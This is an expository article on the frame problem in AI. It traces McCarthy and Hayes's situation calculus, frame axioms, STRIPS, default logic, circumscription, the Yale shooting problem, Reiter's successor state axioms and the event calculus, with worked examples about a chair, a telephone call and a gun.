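# The Frame Problem in AI: How an Agent Determines What Is Relevant in a Changing World

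## What is the frame problem, and how did McCarthy and Hayes come upon it?

The frame problem in artificial intelligence was originally a problem in logic about how a program can describe what an action does without a separate statement for everything the action leaves unchanged. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). From the late 1970s, philosophers used the name for the broader puzzle of how anything that thinks finds the few facts relevant to its task among all the facts it knows. Writers still use the name both ways, which has confused a fair amount of the debate.

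An agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts to reach goals, so a person is an agent and a robot can be one. An action is something the agent can do, such as dialling a number. A situation is the state of the whole world at one instant. A fluent is a property of the world that can differ from one situation to the next, such as where a cup is, whether it is raining in Boston, or who has the telephone. Deduction is inference in which the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. This strictness makes deduction attractive for a machine that has to be right, but it also causes the frame problem, because deduction never fills in a fact that the premises leave out, however obvious.

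### A program that proves its plan before acting

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that, given a goal, would reason in a formal language from what it knows, prove that a certain strategy will achieve the goal, and then carry the strategy out. McCarthy had pursued this idea since the late 1950s under the name Advice Taker, and in *Situations, actions, and causal laws* (1963) he sketched a formal theory of situations and actions for it. When he first presented the Advice Taker, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel commented that it involved some philosophical presuppositions. The 1969 paper is partly a reply, in which McCarthy and Hayes acknowledge these presuppositions, including that the physical world exists and "already contains some intelligent machines called people," and that our common-sense view of it is roughly correct.

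McCarthy and Hayes also split intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. They thought most work in AI until then had gone into the heuristic part, and their own paper deals only with the epistemological part. To avoid dealing with search, they imagined a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me". An experimenter gives the program a proof step by step, and the program checks each step. Once the proof establishes that the program ought to do something, the program does it.

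The frame problem lies in the premises, so it arises even for the Missouri program. The program would get stuck even with an assistant who could instantly find any proof that exists, because there is no proof to find from the obvious premises.

The formal language of the paper is the situation calculus. Nobody could write out the complete state of the universe, so the program only ever holds some facts about a situation. A fluent is, strictly, a function that takes a situation and returns a value: raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. Actions come in through one more function, result(p, σ, s), which stands for the situation that comes about when person p carries out strategy σ starting from s. These pieces are enough to state what an action achieves. One of McCarthy and Hayes's examples is a safe. Their formula sets three conditions: in situation s person p has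 key k, the key fits safe sf, and p is at the safe. If all three hold, then so does this:

open(sf, result(p, opens(sf, k), s))

The formula means that the safe is open in the situation that results when p opens it with the key. This is the only fact the formula gives about the new situation, so it doesn't determine whether p still has the key.

### The telephone call

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the consequences with a homely example. Person p wants to talk to person q. The plan has two steps: look q up in the phone book, then dial the number. They wrote down seven premises that seem to cover it, with s₀ for the starting situation:

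1. In s₀, p has the phone book.
2. In s₀, the phone book lists q.
3. In any situation, if p has the book and the book lists q, then after looking q up p has the right idea of q's number.
4. In any situation, if q is at home and p has a telephone, then p's dialling q's number results in a situation where the two are in conversation.
5. In s₀, q is at home.
6. The object called Telephone is a telephone.
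7. In s₀, p has Telephone.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 together imply that p has the right number in mind in s₁, the situation after the look-up, so dialling the number p has in mind is then the same act as dialling q's number. The proof must then apply premise 4 in s₁, which requires that q be at home in s₁, that p have some object in s₁, and that the object be a telephone. The object is a telephone in s₁ because premise 6 mentions no situation and therefore holds in all of them. But premise 5 puts q at home only in s₀, and premise 7 gives p the telephone only in s₀. No premise implies that either fact still holds in s₁, so the proof cannot be completed.

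The program is correct by the standards of deduction, even if it seems obtuse, because the conclusion does not follow from the seven premises. In a world where opening a phone book makes every telephone in the house vanish, all seven premises could be true and the call would never take place.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by rewriting premise 3. Roughly, the new version states that if q is at some place y, p has some object x, p has the phone book and the book lists q, then after the look-up q is still at y, p still has x, and p knows the number. With q's home as y and Telephone as x, the proof works. McCarthy and Hayes called the added hypotheses "quite ad hoc", and a slightly larger problem shows why. The new premise guarantees that q stays in place while p looks up the number, but it doesn't cover anyone else. If p also means to ring a third person, the program cannot show that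 this person is still at home after the look-up, and somebody has to write another clause.

Researchers with working theorem-provers met the same obstacle. *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (Raphael, 1970) describes how Raphael's colleague C. C. Green used a theorem-proving program to plan a robot's movements. An axiom gives the position of a box in the initial state. After the robot goes from A to C without touching the box, the program cannot work out where the box is in the new state without a further axiom that everything except the robot stays where it was when the robot moves. Raphael credited Green's work with making the group see early how much the frame problem mattered.

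### How many statements it takes

A frame axiom is a formula used to state that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes saw that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write mn frame axioms.

The smallest interesting case is in a draft that McCarthy wrote in 1987, *The Frame Problem Today*. There are two actions, moving a block and painting a block, and two properties, location and colour. Two axioms give the effects: a block that someone moves ends up at its destination (if the way is clear and the block is not too heavy), and a block that someone paints takes on the new colour. Then come the frame axioms:

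- Moving a block changes no block's colour.
- Moving a block changes no other block's location.
- Painting a block changes no block's location.
- Painting a block changes no other block's colour.

Two kinds of action and two kinds of property require four frame axioms, already twice the number of axioms that describe a change. Each frame axiom covers all blocks, so the count depends on the number of kinds of action and property, not on the number of blocks.

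With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, there are 100,000 action-fluent pairs. Suppose each action changes five fluents, which is generous for most everyday actions. Then 500 statements describe what changes and 99,500 describe what stays the same. Every addition requires more statements. A new property, such as whether a surface is sticky, requires up to 100 more, one for each action already in the program.

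McCarthy had a further argument that something must be wrong with this. In an earlier draft of *The Frame Problem Today*, he pointed out that people are not conscious of holding large numbers of frame facts and do not recite them when they tell each other what an action does. A brain may well store things its owner never notices, so the point about consciousness is weak. His point about conversation is better, because a listener who hears that someone painted the chair blue draws the right conclusion about where the chair is without being told.

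### Ways out in the 1969 paper

The problem is named after one of its proposed remedies. McCarthy and Hayes suggested attaching a number of fluents to a "frame" and describing an action by naming only the fluents it changes, with all others in the frame presumed to stay the same. McCarthy later traced the word to the coordinate frames of geometry, where a point can move along one axis and keep its other coordinates. He also conceded that the 1969 paper had not explained the problem clearly enough, and that "persistence problem", a term some people had started to use, might be a better name.

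McCarthy and Hayes modeled frames on the assignment statement in ALGOL, a programming language of the time. When a programmer writes n := 5, the variable n takes the value 5 and every other variable keeps its value without the programmer mentioning it. p's move to place y is then written location(p) := y. McCarthy and Hayes noticed that this is too strong, because p may be unable to get to y. They wrote location(p) := tryfor(y, x) instead, where tryfor gives y if p gets through and the starting place x if something blocks the way.

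The 1987 draft explains how this removes the need for separate frame axioms. The logic of assignment contains a general axiom that giving a new value to one variable leaves the contents of every different variable unchanged. If fluents are treated as variables, this one axiom replaces the whole list. The program does have to be able to prove that two fluents are different, for example that the location of a block is not the same thing as its colour. The naive method takes a number of statements that grows with the square of the number of fluents. McCarthy remarked that there is a way to make it grow only in proportion to the number of fluents, but left finding it as an exercise.

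A less technical problem is that fluents often depend on each other, whereas assignment works because variables in a program do not. McCarthy and Hayes gave this one sentence, and McCarthy returned to it in his 1980 notes, *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*. If we describe a stack of blocks by which block is directly on which, the presumption that everything else stays put works well. It fails if we add the property of being somewhere above another block, because one move can change many facts about what is above what. The fix is to treat "on" as primary and derive "above" from it, but in larger areas of everyday knowledge it is unclear which properties are primary. McCarthy's example was Pat, who went from Palo Alto to Boston. Whether his wife, car and clothes went with him depends on whether he was moving house or taking a trip.

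The other main remedy started from the worry that premises 3 and 4 of the telephone example are, taken literally, false. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could spoil the call: the page with q's number may be missing, p may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, the telephone company may have printed it wrongly, q may have got the telephone only recently, the phone system may be out of order, or something may suddenly incapacitate q. One could add a condition to the premises for each of these, but anyone can keep thinking of more, so the list would never be complete.

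McCarthy and Hayes proposed adding three operators to the language: "normally", "consistent" and "probably". The premise about dialling becomes that if q is at home, then *normally* p's dialling leads to a conversation. A sentence is *consistent* if it does not contradict the sentences the program already has. The program may infer "probably Φ" from "normally Φ" and "consistent Φ". If it has no information that the telephone system is faulty, it concludes that p and q will probably talk. Suppose it is then given the premises that the system is broken and that nobody holds a telephone conversation over a broken system. The conversation is no longer consistent with the program's sentences, so the program can no longer conclude that it will probably happen.

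That last step departs from ordinary deduction, in which a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. Logicians later developed systems that allow such removals, called non-monotonic logics. McCarthy and Hayes thought that many of the cases that call for frames might be handled the same way. For example, someone who looks up a telephone number normally still has the telephone afterwards.

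McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged that no procedure can determine for every sentence whether it is consistent with a given set, so a real program would have to rely on what a particular proof method can establish. The system might also conclude both that something is probably true and that it is probably false, which they thought should prompt a search for the contradiction. They warned that the ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless". But they did not think that attaching numerical probabilities to every sentence would be an adequate substitute, mainly because the information needed to assign the numbers is usually unavailable.

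In one paragraph near the end of the paper, McCarthy and Hayes suggest a third approach, which is to carry every fluent over to the new situation, whether or not it is still true, and add the effects of the action. The result will often contradict itself. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of hypothetical reasoning included a method for restoring consistency in such cases, and whatever the method removed would be what the action had changed. McCarthy and Hayes had not investigated this in detail.

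### The objection to predicting sequences

All this is laborious, so McCarthy and Hayes asked whether a simpler scheme might produce intelligence. They attributed one candidate to several investigators of the 1950s and 1960s, who held that intelligence is the ability to predict how a sequence will continue from its past. On this view, experience is a sequence of events and intelligent people can tell what comes next, so researchers should write programs that extrapolate sequences.

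Their answer uses two tests for a representation. A representation is metaphysically adequate if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. It is epistemologically adequate if someone can use it in practice to express the facts they have. Representing experience as one long sequence passes the first test but, they argued, fails the second. What we know about the world is divided into many aspects that interact only weakly, and a machine that received experience as an undifferentiated stream would first have to work out the encoding, which is harder than anything the sequence programs attempted. Our knowledge also does not let us predict exact sequences. Someone who follows a football game well can predict that a tired team will start to fumble, but not the play of light and shadow or each movement of the crowd.

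This seems right about the football fan, but it has aged badly as a judgment of the method. Language models learn in large part by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, and they have become far more capable than the fact-manipulating programs that McCarthy and Hayes had in mind. Text is admittedly an easier sequence than raw sensation, because the people who wrote it had already done much of the encoding. A text can state outright that "the team is getting tired."

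McCarthy and Hayes were less dismissive of evolving intelligent programs by simulated natural selection, which would also avoid the philosophy. They wrote that this might succeed but looked dangerous, because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand "might get out of control".

### Three questions under one name

At least three questions now go by the name "frame problem", and the telephone call can serve to tell them apart.

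The logical frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969, is how to state what an action does without also stating everything it leaves unchanged. For example, someone describing the effects of looking up a phone number might also have to state that the telephone is still there, that the person to be called hasn't left, and that the walls are the same colour. The problem concerns what to write down, so it would remain even if computers were infinitely fast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved it.

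A program needs an efficient way to compute the new state of affairs. Even with a neat general rule about what stays the same, it would be absurd for a program with a million facts on file to check after every look-up that each still holds. Raphael was already leaning toward this computational view of the frame problem in 1970, when he compared it to finding a winning move in chess, where a straightforward method exists but is usually worthless. He imagined a robot that represents the world with 1,000 facts and plans four steps ahead, with six plausible actions at each step. That makes about 1,000 possible worlds to consider, and a full copy of the facts for each would come to a million entries. If an action changes only three facts, storing just the changes takes far less space, but the program must then keep track of which old facts still hold. Inferred facts make this harder. If box B2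 sits on box B1 and B1 is at position B, the program may have inferred that B2 is at B as well. Pushing B1 away makes that conclusion false, even though the description of the action includes no effect on B2.

The two questions are easy to confuse. *ProRAC* (2025), which presents a method for reasoning about actions with language models, describes the frame problem as one of "efficiently representing and reasoning about" what an action leaves unchanged, which covers both questions.

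The relevance problem is how an agent finds what is *relevant* to what it is doing, and this is what most philosophers mean by the frame problem. Suppose someone about to phone a friend knows that there was a storm last night, that the friend's daughter is getting married today, and what tea costs. The storm could affect whether the line works, and the wedding could affect whether anybody is home, though neither fact is about telephones. The caller somehow thinks of both and leaves out the price of tea, apparently without having to consider and reject it. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Daniel Dennett knowingly used the term "frame problem" for this broader problem, with apologies to McCarthy and Hayes, and borrowed Hayes's phrase for it, "the whole pudding".

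McCarthy did not much like this. In his 1985 notes on Dennett's essay, he proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow question and finding a more descriptive name for the general one. Hayes and the AI researcher Drew McDermott went further, protesting that the philosophers' issues had no connection with the original problem, as Lormand (1998) reports in *Frame Problem*. They had a point, because a tidy way to write down non-effects does not tell anyone which facts to think about. But Dennett suspected that solutions to the narrow problem might only move the difficulty elsewhere, and the 1969 paper gives him some support. Its program may conclude that the call will probably go through only if that conclusion is consistent with all its other information, including facts about the storm, the wedding and the price of tea.

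## How can a program state what an action leaves unchanged?

Nearly every answer rests on the common-sense law of inertia, the assumption that a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. The law is easy to state in English, but researchers took about twenty years to find versions in formal logic that didn't lead to absurd conclusions.

### A chair that someone paints and moves

The example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is an object that starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Let the object be a chair, let S₀ be the starting situation, and write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, which is a shorter form of McCarthy and Hayes's result function. Two effect axioms describe what the actions achieve:

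- Colour(x, c, do(Paint(x, c), s)): an object that someone paints with colour c then has colour c.
- Position(x, p, do(Move(x, p), s)): an object that someone moves to place p is then at p.

The effect axioms imply that the chair is blue in S₁, the situation after the painting, and in the garden in S₂, the situation after the move. They don't imply that it is still blue in S₂. Both axioms and the facts about S₀ would also be true in a world where carrying an object always turns it green, and in that world the chair would be green in S₂.

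Two frame axioms close the gap:

- Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, do(Move(x, p), s))
- Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, do(Paint(x, c), s))

The axiom about colour rules out the world in which the chair is green, so the chair is blue in S₂, as it was in S₁. For a single chair, we need only these two axioms. With more actions and fluents, the number of axioms grows towards McCarthy and Hayes's worst case of mn, for n actions and m fluents.

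Frame axioms also have exceptions. An axiom stating that moving the chair to place p leaves its colour unchanged is false if p is a pot of green paint. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, makes the same point with toy blocks. Lifting one block off another normally leaves a third block clear, but not if the lifting causes a fourth block to land on it. The programmer has to add a condition to the axiom each time such an exception comes up.

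In 1973, Hayes surveyed the competing remedies in *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence* and put them into a common notation. The early remedy that worked best in practice did not involve proving that things stay the same.

### Add lists and delete lists

In STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, a state is just a list of facts. An action consists of a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. Moving the chair from the house to the garden looks like this:

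- Precondition: Position(Chair, House)
- Delete: Position(Chair, House)
- Add: Position(Chair, Garden)

To compute the next state, the program checks the action's precondition, removes the facts on the delete list, adds those on the add list and leaves all other facts unchanged. In symbols, new state = (old state − delete list) ∪ add list. If the old state is {Colour(Chair, Blue), Position(Chair, House)} and the action moves the chair to the garden, the new state is {Colour(Chair, Blue), Position(Chair, Garden)}. The chair is still blue because its colour was not on the delete list. The law of inertia is part of the procedure, so the program doesn't need a formula about colour.

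This works only if the two lists name everything the action changes, and if nothing else in the world changes at the same time. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) lists four limits of the basic language. It cannot describe an action with an uncertain outcome, a law that connects one fluent with another, two actions at the same time, or an action that only gathers information. The limit on simultaneous actions matters because lifting the left side of a table and then the right has a different result from lifting both together, especially if a glass of water is on the table.

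Later planning languages removed some of these limits but kept the basic scheme. PDDL, the usual language for planning problems today, descends from STRIPS. *OntoPlan* (2026) describes a robot planner in which language-model agents interpret an instruction and look up the objects it refers to, and a PDDL planner then produces the plan. The system records an action's effects by adding facts to a symbolic model of the scene and deleting others. It also assumes the scene is fully observable, which keeps it close to the conditions under which the STRIPS procedure is safe.

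### Defaults with open-ended exceptions

Logicians wanted to write the law of inertia as a logical statement, not just a procedure, so that a program could reason with it in any direction, for example from a result back to its cause. Classical logic makes this difficult because it is monotonic, meaning a new premise never removes a conclusion.

Suppose a program's premises imply that a chair stays blue wherever anyone moves it. If we add that one of those places is a pot of green paint, and that anything put into green paint comes out green, the premises still imply that the chair comes out blue, but now also that it comes out green. To avoid this contradiction, the programmer would have had to exclude paint pots from the start, along with rain on wet paint, a child with a paintbrush, and anything else that might change the chair's colour on the way. Nobody can complete that list, and until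 it is complete, the program cannot justify any conclusion about the chair's colour after a move.

A non-monotonic logic avoids the need for such a list. Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, adds special rules to the ordinary ones. As Gryz shows, one such rule can replace all the frame axioms: if a fluent holds in a situation, and it is consistent to assume that it still holds after the action, conclude that it still holds. The chair is blue in S₁ and nothing contradicts its being blue in S₂, so the program may conclude that it is still blue. Adding the facts about green paint makes that assumption inconsistent, so the program can no longer draw the conclusion. McCarthy and Hayes had sketched something close to this in 1969 with "normally" and "consistent", but Reiter defined exactly which conclusions follow.

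The definition allows more than one answer. For example, a program might have two defaults, that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The program can apply either default to him, but applying one blocks the other, so there are two acceptable sets of conclusions, which logicians call extensions. That seems reasonable for Nixon, but not in an example from Gryz. Hermann speaks Pennsylvania Dutch, a form of German. Speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch are usually born in Pennsylvania, and speakers of German are usually not born in the United States. These defaults also produce two extensions, although any person would say that Hermann was probably born in Pennsylvania.

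Preferring the more specific default would settle Hermann's case, but it doesn't help when the two conflicting defaults are instances of the same rule, as they often are with inertia.

McCarthy's own non-monotonic method, circumscription, ran into just this. It uses a predicate Abnormal(f, a, s), meaning that fluent f is an exception to inertia when someone does a in s. One formula then expresses the law:

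f(s) ∧ ¬Abnormal(f, a, s) → f(do(a, s))

Each effect axiom also states its own exception. Painting an object is abnormal with respect to its colour, and moving an object is abnormal with respect to its position. So far this is classical logic, and it proves nothing about the chair, since moving it might be abnormal with respect to colour too. The non-monotonic step is to consider only the models (complete ways the world could be, consistent with the formulas) in which as little as possible is abnormal. If Φ is the conjunction of all the formulas, its circumscription is

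Φ ∧ ¬∃q [Φ(q) ∧ q < Abnormal]

Here Φ(q) is Φ with Abnormal replaced by q, and q < Abnormal means that q covers only abnormal cases, but not all of them. The formula requires that Φ be true and that no smaller set of exceptions would satisfy it. A model in which the chair turns green on its way to the garden contains an unnecessary exception, so it is ruled out. The chair is blue in all the remaining models. To deal with paint pots, the programmer only has to add a formula stating that moving an object into a paint pot is abnormal with respect to its colour, without changing the existing formulas.

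### The gun that unloads itself

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, found a story for which this gives the wrong answer. Fred is alive at the start, and someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at him. Loading makes the gun loaded, and waiting has no effects. If the gun is loaded, shooting is abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive, and he is dead afterwards.

The expected conclusion is that Fred dies. But there are two models in which the set of exceptions cannot get any smaller:

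| | Expected model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Loaded, Fred alive | Loaded, Fred alive |
| After waiting | Loaded, Fred alive | **Not loaded**, Fred alive |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The exception to inertia | Fred's life ends during the shooting | The gun's being loaded ends during the waiting |

Each model contains one exception that the other lacks. Neither set of exceptions is smaller, so circumscription keeps both models. The program can conclude only what is true in both, so it cannot conclude that Fred is dead.

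This problem doesn't arise in the chair example because moving a chair changes its position whatever happened earlier, but the effect of shooting depends on a fact that has to persist until the shot. One unexplained change in the middle of the story can therefore remove an expected change at the end, and comparing only sets of exceptions gives no grounds for rejecting that outcome.

STRIPS handles the story correctly. Loading adds Loaded, waiting adds and deletes nothing, and shooting deletes Alive if Loaded is still on the list of facts, which it is. This works because the STRIPS rule is an instruction that runs forwards in time, not an ordinary implication. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that an implication from "loaded" to "not alive" is equivalent to one from "alive" to "not loaded". If the rule worked that way, shooting at a living person would unload the gun.

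In 1988, Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which changes happen as late as possible. Fred's death comes later than the unexplained unloading, so this rule selects the expected model. But a preference for late changes sometimes gives unreasonable results. If someone parks a car on Monday and finds it gone on Wednesday, the rule implies that it was stolen at the last possible moment. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues call the approach ad hoc and report that other researchers found examples it handles badly.

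Other proposals tied each change to an action. Vladimir Lifschitz and Arkady Rabinov suggested in 1989 that an action should suspend inertia for exactly the fluents that it modifies. During the 1990s, many researchers turned to logics that distinguish between a fact being true and there being a reason for it to be true. These logics rule out the unwanted model because waiting is not a reason for the gun to become unloaded. According to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, researchers now accept that a theory should exclude changes without a cause rather than minimize the total amount of change.

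### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that does not require non-monotonic logic. It reorganises the ordinary effect axioms by fluent instead of by action.

Take any fluent F. Let γ⁺(a, s) be the condition under which doing a in s makes F true, and let γ⁻(a, s) be the condition under which doing a in s makes it false. When F is "the chair is blue", γ⁺ is that a is the action of painting the chair blue, and γ⁻ is that a is the action of painting it some other colour. The effect axioms for F now take this form:

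- γ⁺(a, s) → F(do(a, s))
- γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))

Next comes the assumption that does the work, which is that γ⁺ and γ⁻ cover *every* way in which F can change:

- If F is false in s and true in do(a, s), then γ⁺(a, s).
- If F is true in s and false in do(a, s), then γ⁻(a, s).

Suppose that F is true after the action. Then γ⁻ cannot have been the case, because it would have made F false. Either F was true before, or it was false before and has become true, which by the completeness assumption requires γ⁺. In the other direction, γ⁺ makes F true directly. And if F was true before and γ⁻ is not the case, F must still be true, since by the completeness assumption it could only have become false through γ⁻. Together these steps give the successor state axiom:

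F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

In words, F holds after a if and only if a makes F true, or F held already and a does not make it false. For colours in general, the axiom is

Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃c′ (c′ ≠ c ∧ a = Paint(x, c′)))

The axiom determines how moving affects colour, even though it never mentions moving. To find out whether the chair is blue in S₂, the program substitutes Move(Chair, Garden) for a. Moving is not painting, so the axiom reduces the question to whether the chair is blue in S₁. The program then applies the axiom again, with Paint(Chair, Blue) for a, and the answer is yes. Reiter called this procedure regression. It turns any question about a later situation into a question about S₀, where the program can look up the facts. In the Yale story, regression traces the question of whether Fred is dead back through the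 waiting to the loading, and the gun cannot become unloaded at any step.

Reiter's method needs fewer axioms because the variable a ranges over all actions. In the earlier example with 1,000 fluents and 99,500 non-effects, it takes 1,000 successor state axioms, whose γ conditions together mention each of the 500 effects once. The program must also state that different action names stand for different actions. For 100 actions, this takes 4,950 inequalities, one for each pair, but they can be written mechanically, and many logic programming systems build them in.

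The drawback is the completeness assumption. A successor state axiom is an "if and only if", so someone who learns about paint pots can't just add a formula, as they could with circumscription. They have to add a new case to γ⁺ and γ⁻ in the axiom for colour. The logic is monotonic again because the author now does the revising. This is reasonable for a warehouse or a database, since somebody designed the system and knows what can change what. It is less clear that anyone could know this for a kitchen. Schubert, whose work Reiter built on, had already pointed to this limit in his *monotonic solution of the frame problem*, noting that there was no uniform strategy for deciding which fluents an agent can affect.

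The method suits contracts because a lawyer has usually tried to list everything that can alter an obligation. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, treat obligations as persisting the way colours do. In their example, an agent who unlocks a door acquires an obligation to get it locked, and the obligation lasts until something explicitly ends it. They point out that paying a fine should change the status of that one obligation and leave the person's other contracts unchanged.

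### The event calculus

The basic situation calculus describes what *would* happen if someone did one thing after another. According to Brachman and Levesque (2005), it cannot express an action's duration or timing, simultaneous actions, continuous change, or even the fact that an action has actually occurred.

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot designed the event calculus in 1986 for keeping track of events that do take place, especially in databases. It replaces branching situations with a single timeline. In the version that Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, presents for beginners, the author writes which events happen when, and which fluents each kind of event initiates or terminates. Three general axioms do the rest:

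- A fluent holds at time t if it held at time 0 and no event has terminated it in between.
- A fluent holds at time t if an earlier event initiated it and no event has terminated it since.
- An event terminates a fluent between two times if and only if it happens between them and is of a kind that terminates the fluent.

Suppose someone paints the chair blue at ten o'clock and moves it to the garden at noon. The painting initiated "blue" at ten. The only event since then is the move, and no formula lists moving as an event that terminates a colour. The program can therefore conclude that the chair is still blue at one, provided that it may treat the absence of a formula as the absence of an effect and may assume that no unrecorded event, such as a repainting, occurred in the meantime.

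These are two separate defaults, one about what actions do and one about which events occur. Shanahan uses circumscription for both but applies it to each part of the theory separately. The program first minimises the effects of actions, using only the formulas about effects. Then it minimises the events, using only the story. This is enough to conclude that Fred dies. In Shanahan's version, the gunman sneezes instead of waiting. No formula gives sneezing any effects, so the first step establishes that it has none before the program considers the story. The program therefore can't keep Fred alive by supposing that the sneeze unloaded the gun.

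In most of Shanahan's examples, circumscription turns each "if" in the formulas into an "if and only if", which he compares to Reiter's solution. The practical difference is that a programmer can still write the "if" formulas one at a time and add a paint pot later, and the circumscription recomputes the complete version.

A program can also exempt a fluent from the law of inertia. In a variant of the Yale story, the gunman spins the chamber of a revolver before he shoots, as in Russian roulette. Spinning "releases" the fluent Loaded from inertia, so neither Fred's death nor his survival follows, which is the correct result. Shanahan admits that this version is somewhat flawed, since a released fluent may flip back and forth any number of times before the shot.

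Engineers now use the event calculus to find meaningful patterns in streams of data. *Efficient Temporal Datalog Materialisation for Composite Event Recognition* (2026) gives the law of inertia as a pair of rules. Under the first, a fluent has a value at one time-point if an event initiated that value at the previous time-point. Under the second, a fluent keeps the value it had at the previous time-point if no event terminated it. One of the paper's examples is a program that monitors the safety of devices.

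These versions of inertia are all-or-nothing. If someone leaves a chair on a pavement, the program concludes that it is still there a year later unless told otherwise. Probabilistic models can do better. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a "survival function", in which the probability that a fact still holds after a time Δ is e^(−λΔ), where λ sets how quickly facts of that kind stop being true. With λ at 0.1 per hour, the chair has a 90 percent chance of still being there after one hour and a 9 percent chance after a day. But someone has to supply a λ for each kind of fact, along with many other probabilities, and McCarthy and Hayes had doubted that anyone could.

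### Indirect effects

If a cushion is lying on the chair, moving the chair to the garden moves the cushion too. The ramification problem is how to derive such indirect effects without writing them into the description of every action. The law of inertia makes this harder, because a program that applies it to the cushion will infer that the cushion is still in the house.

The standard example is a room with two switches, a and b, and a light that is on exactly when both are up or both are down. Switch a is up, b is down, and the light is off. Someone flips a. Now both switches are down, so the light should come on. But a program that only minimizes changes would accept two outcomes. Either the light comes on and b stays down, or the light stays off and b moves up by itself. Each involves one change besides the flipping of a, so the program has the same ambiguity as in the Yale problem, but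 here it arises in a single step.

One remedy is to divide the fluents into basic ones, which obey inertia, and derived ones, which the program recomputes from the basic ones after each action. The switches are basic and the light is derived, so b stays down and the light comes on. McCarthy had done the same with blocks, deriving "above" from "on". Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026), in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, use a related scheme for knowledge graphs, which are large networks of facts with general rules about them. An action inserts and deletes only explicit facts, and a reasoning program then works out what the new set of facts implies. They prove that the indirect effects of an action are exactly the facts that the updated graph implies. If someone unlocks the lock on a secure door, for instance, the graph implies that the door can open, though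 the unlocking rule contains nothing about opening.

The cushion is harder to handle than the light because it doesn't belong permanently to either group. Its position depends on the chair's while it lies there, but if someone picks it up, its position has to persist independently. Causal laws can deal with this because they have a direction. The law would be that if y is on x and x is at p, then this *causes* y to be at p. The cushion's position obeys inertia until a cause overrides it. The law is also consistent with the cushion sliding off and staying in the house, but the theory excludes that outcome because nothing in the story causes the cushion to slide off.

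### Preconditions that nobody can list

A person can move the chair to the garden only if they can lift it, the door is wide enough, nobody is sitting in the chair, it is not bolted to the floor, and the garden is not under water. McCarthy called the difficulty of listing every such condition the qualification problem. The seven ways a telephone call could fail were an early example. He later described a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and the list of requirements has no end.

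Reiter's framework has one precondition axiom for each action, and this is also an "if and only if" statement. For example, Kalala and colleagues write that an agent can unlock something exactly when it is a door, the agent is at it, and it is locked. The axiom does not require the agent to have a key. This omission is acceptable if the model is about obligations and everyone in it has the means to open doors, but a robot that took the axiom literally would make plans that depend on opening doors it cannot open.

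The kind of default that McCarthy and Hayes proposed for the telephone call works better here. It lets a program ignore conditions that nobody has mentioned, though the program must still detect when a condition it does know about applies. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues regard the qualification problem as partly outside the study of action languages. Flipping a switch turns on the light unless a war has destroyed the power line, and in their view the modeller decides whether to include wars in the model before writing the first axiom. This seems right, though it means that a person decides what might matter before the program starts reasoning.

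### Is the logical problem solved?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged as more or less solved, citing books and surveys by Shanahan, Reiter and Lifschitz, all of whom worked on the solutions. The range of cases that later formalisms can handle supports this verdict. Shanahan's event calculus covers indirect effects, uncertain outcomes, simultaneous actions and continuous change, the cases where critics had expected any neat solution to fail.

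Gryz disagrees, writing that no answer to the Yale shooting problem was fully successful and quoting Leora Morgenstern's 1996 judgment that the solutions "have all failed in at least one respect". But the counterexamples he works through, Hermann and the Yale gun, work against default logic and the early use of circumscription, not against successor state axioms or the event calculus, which both give the right answer about the gun. His stronger point is that logic has no good way to codify which information is relevant in a given context. That is true, but McCarthy and Hayes posed a different problem.

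One limit of the later solutions is the amount of computation they require. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, grants that successor state axioms solve the representational side of the frame problem but argues that an inferential side remains, because to compute the whole new state, a program must still apply an axiom to every fluent. His fluent calculus instead computes the new state by applying the changes to the old one, much as STRIPS does, but within a logic.

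Each method is also limited because someone must first supply its vocabulary and a list of causes. People can supply both for environments they design. The harness in which a language-model agent works is one such environment, and it has recently become important. This software gives the model its tools, carries out its calls and enforces rules about what it may do. Some harnesses can load or remove tools while the agent is running. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) uses a causal action theory to work out how such a change affects everything else.

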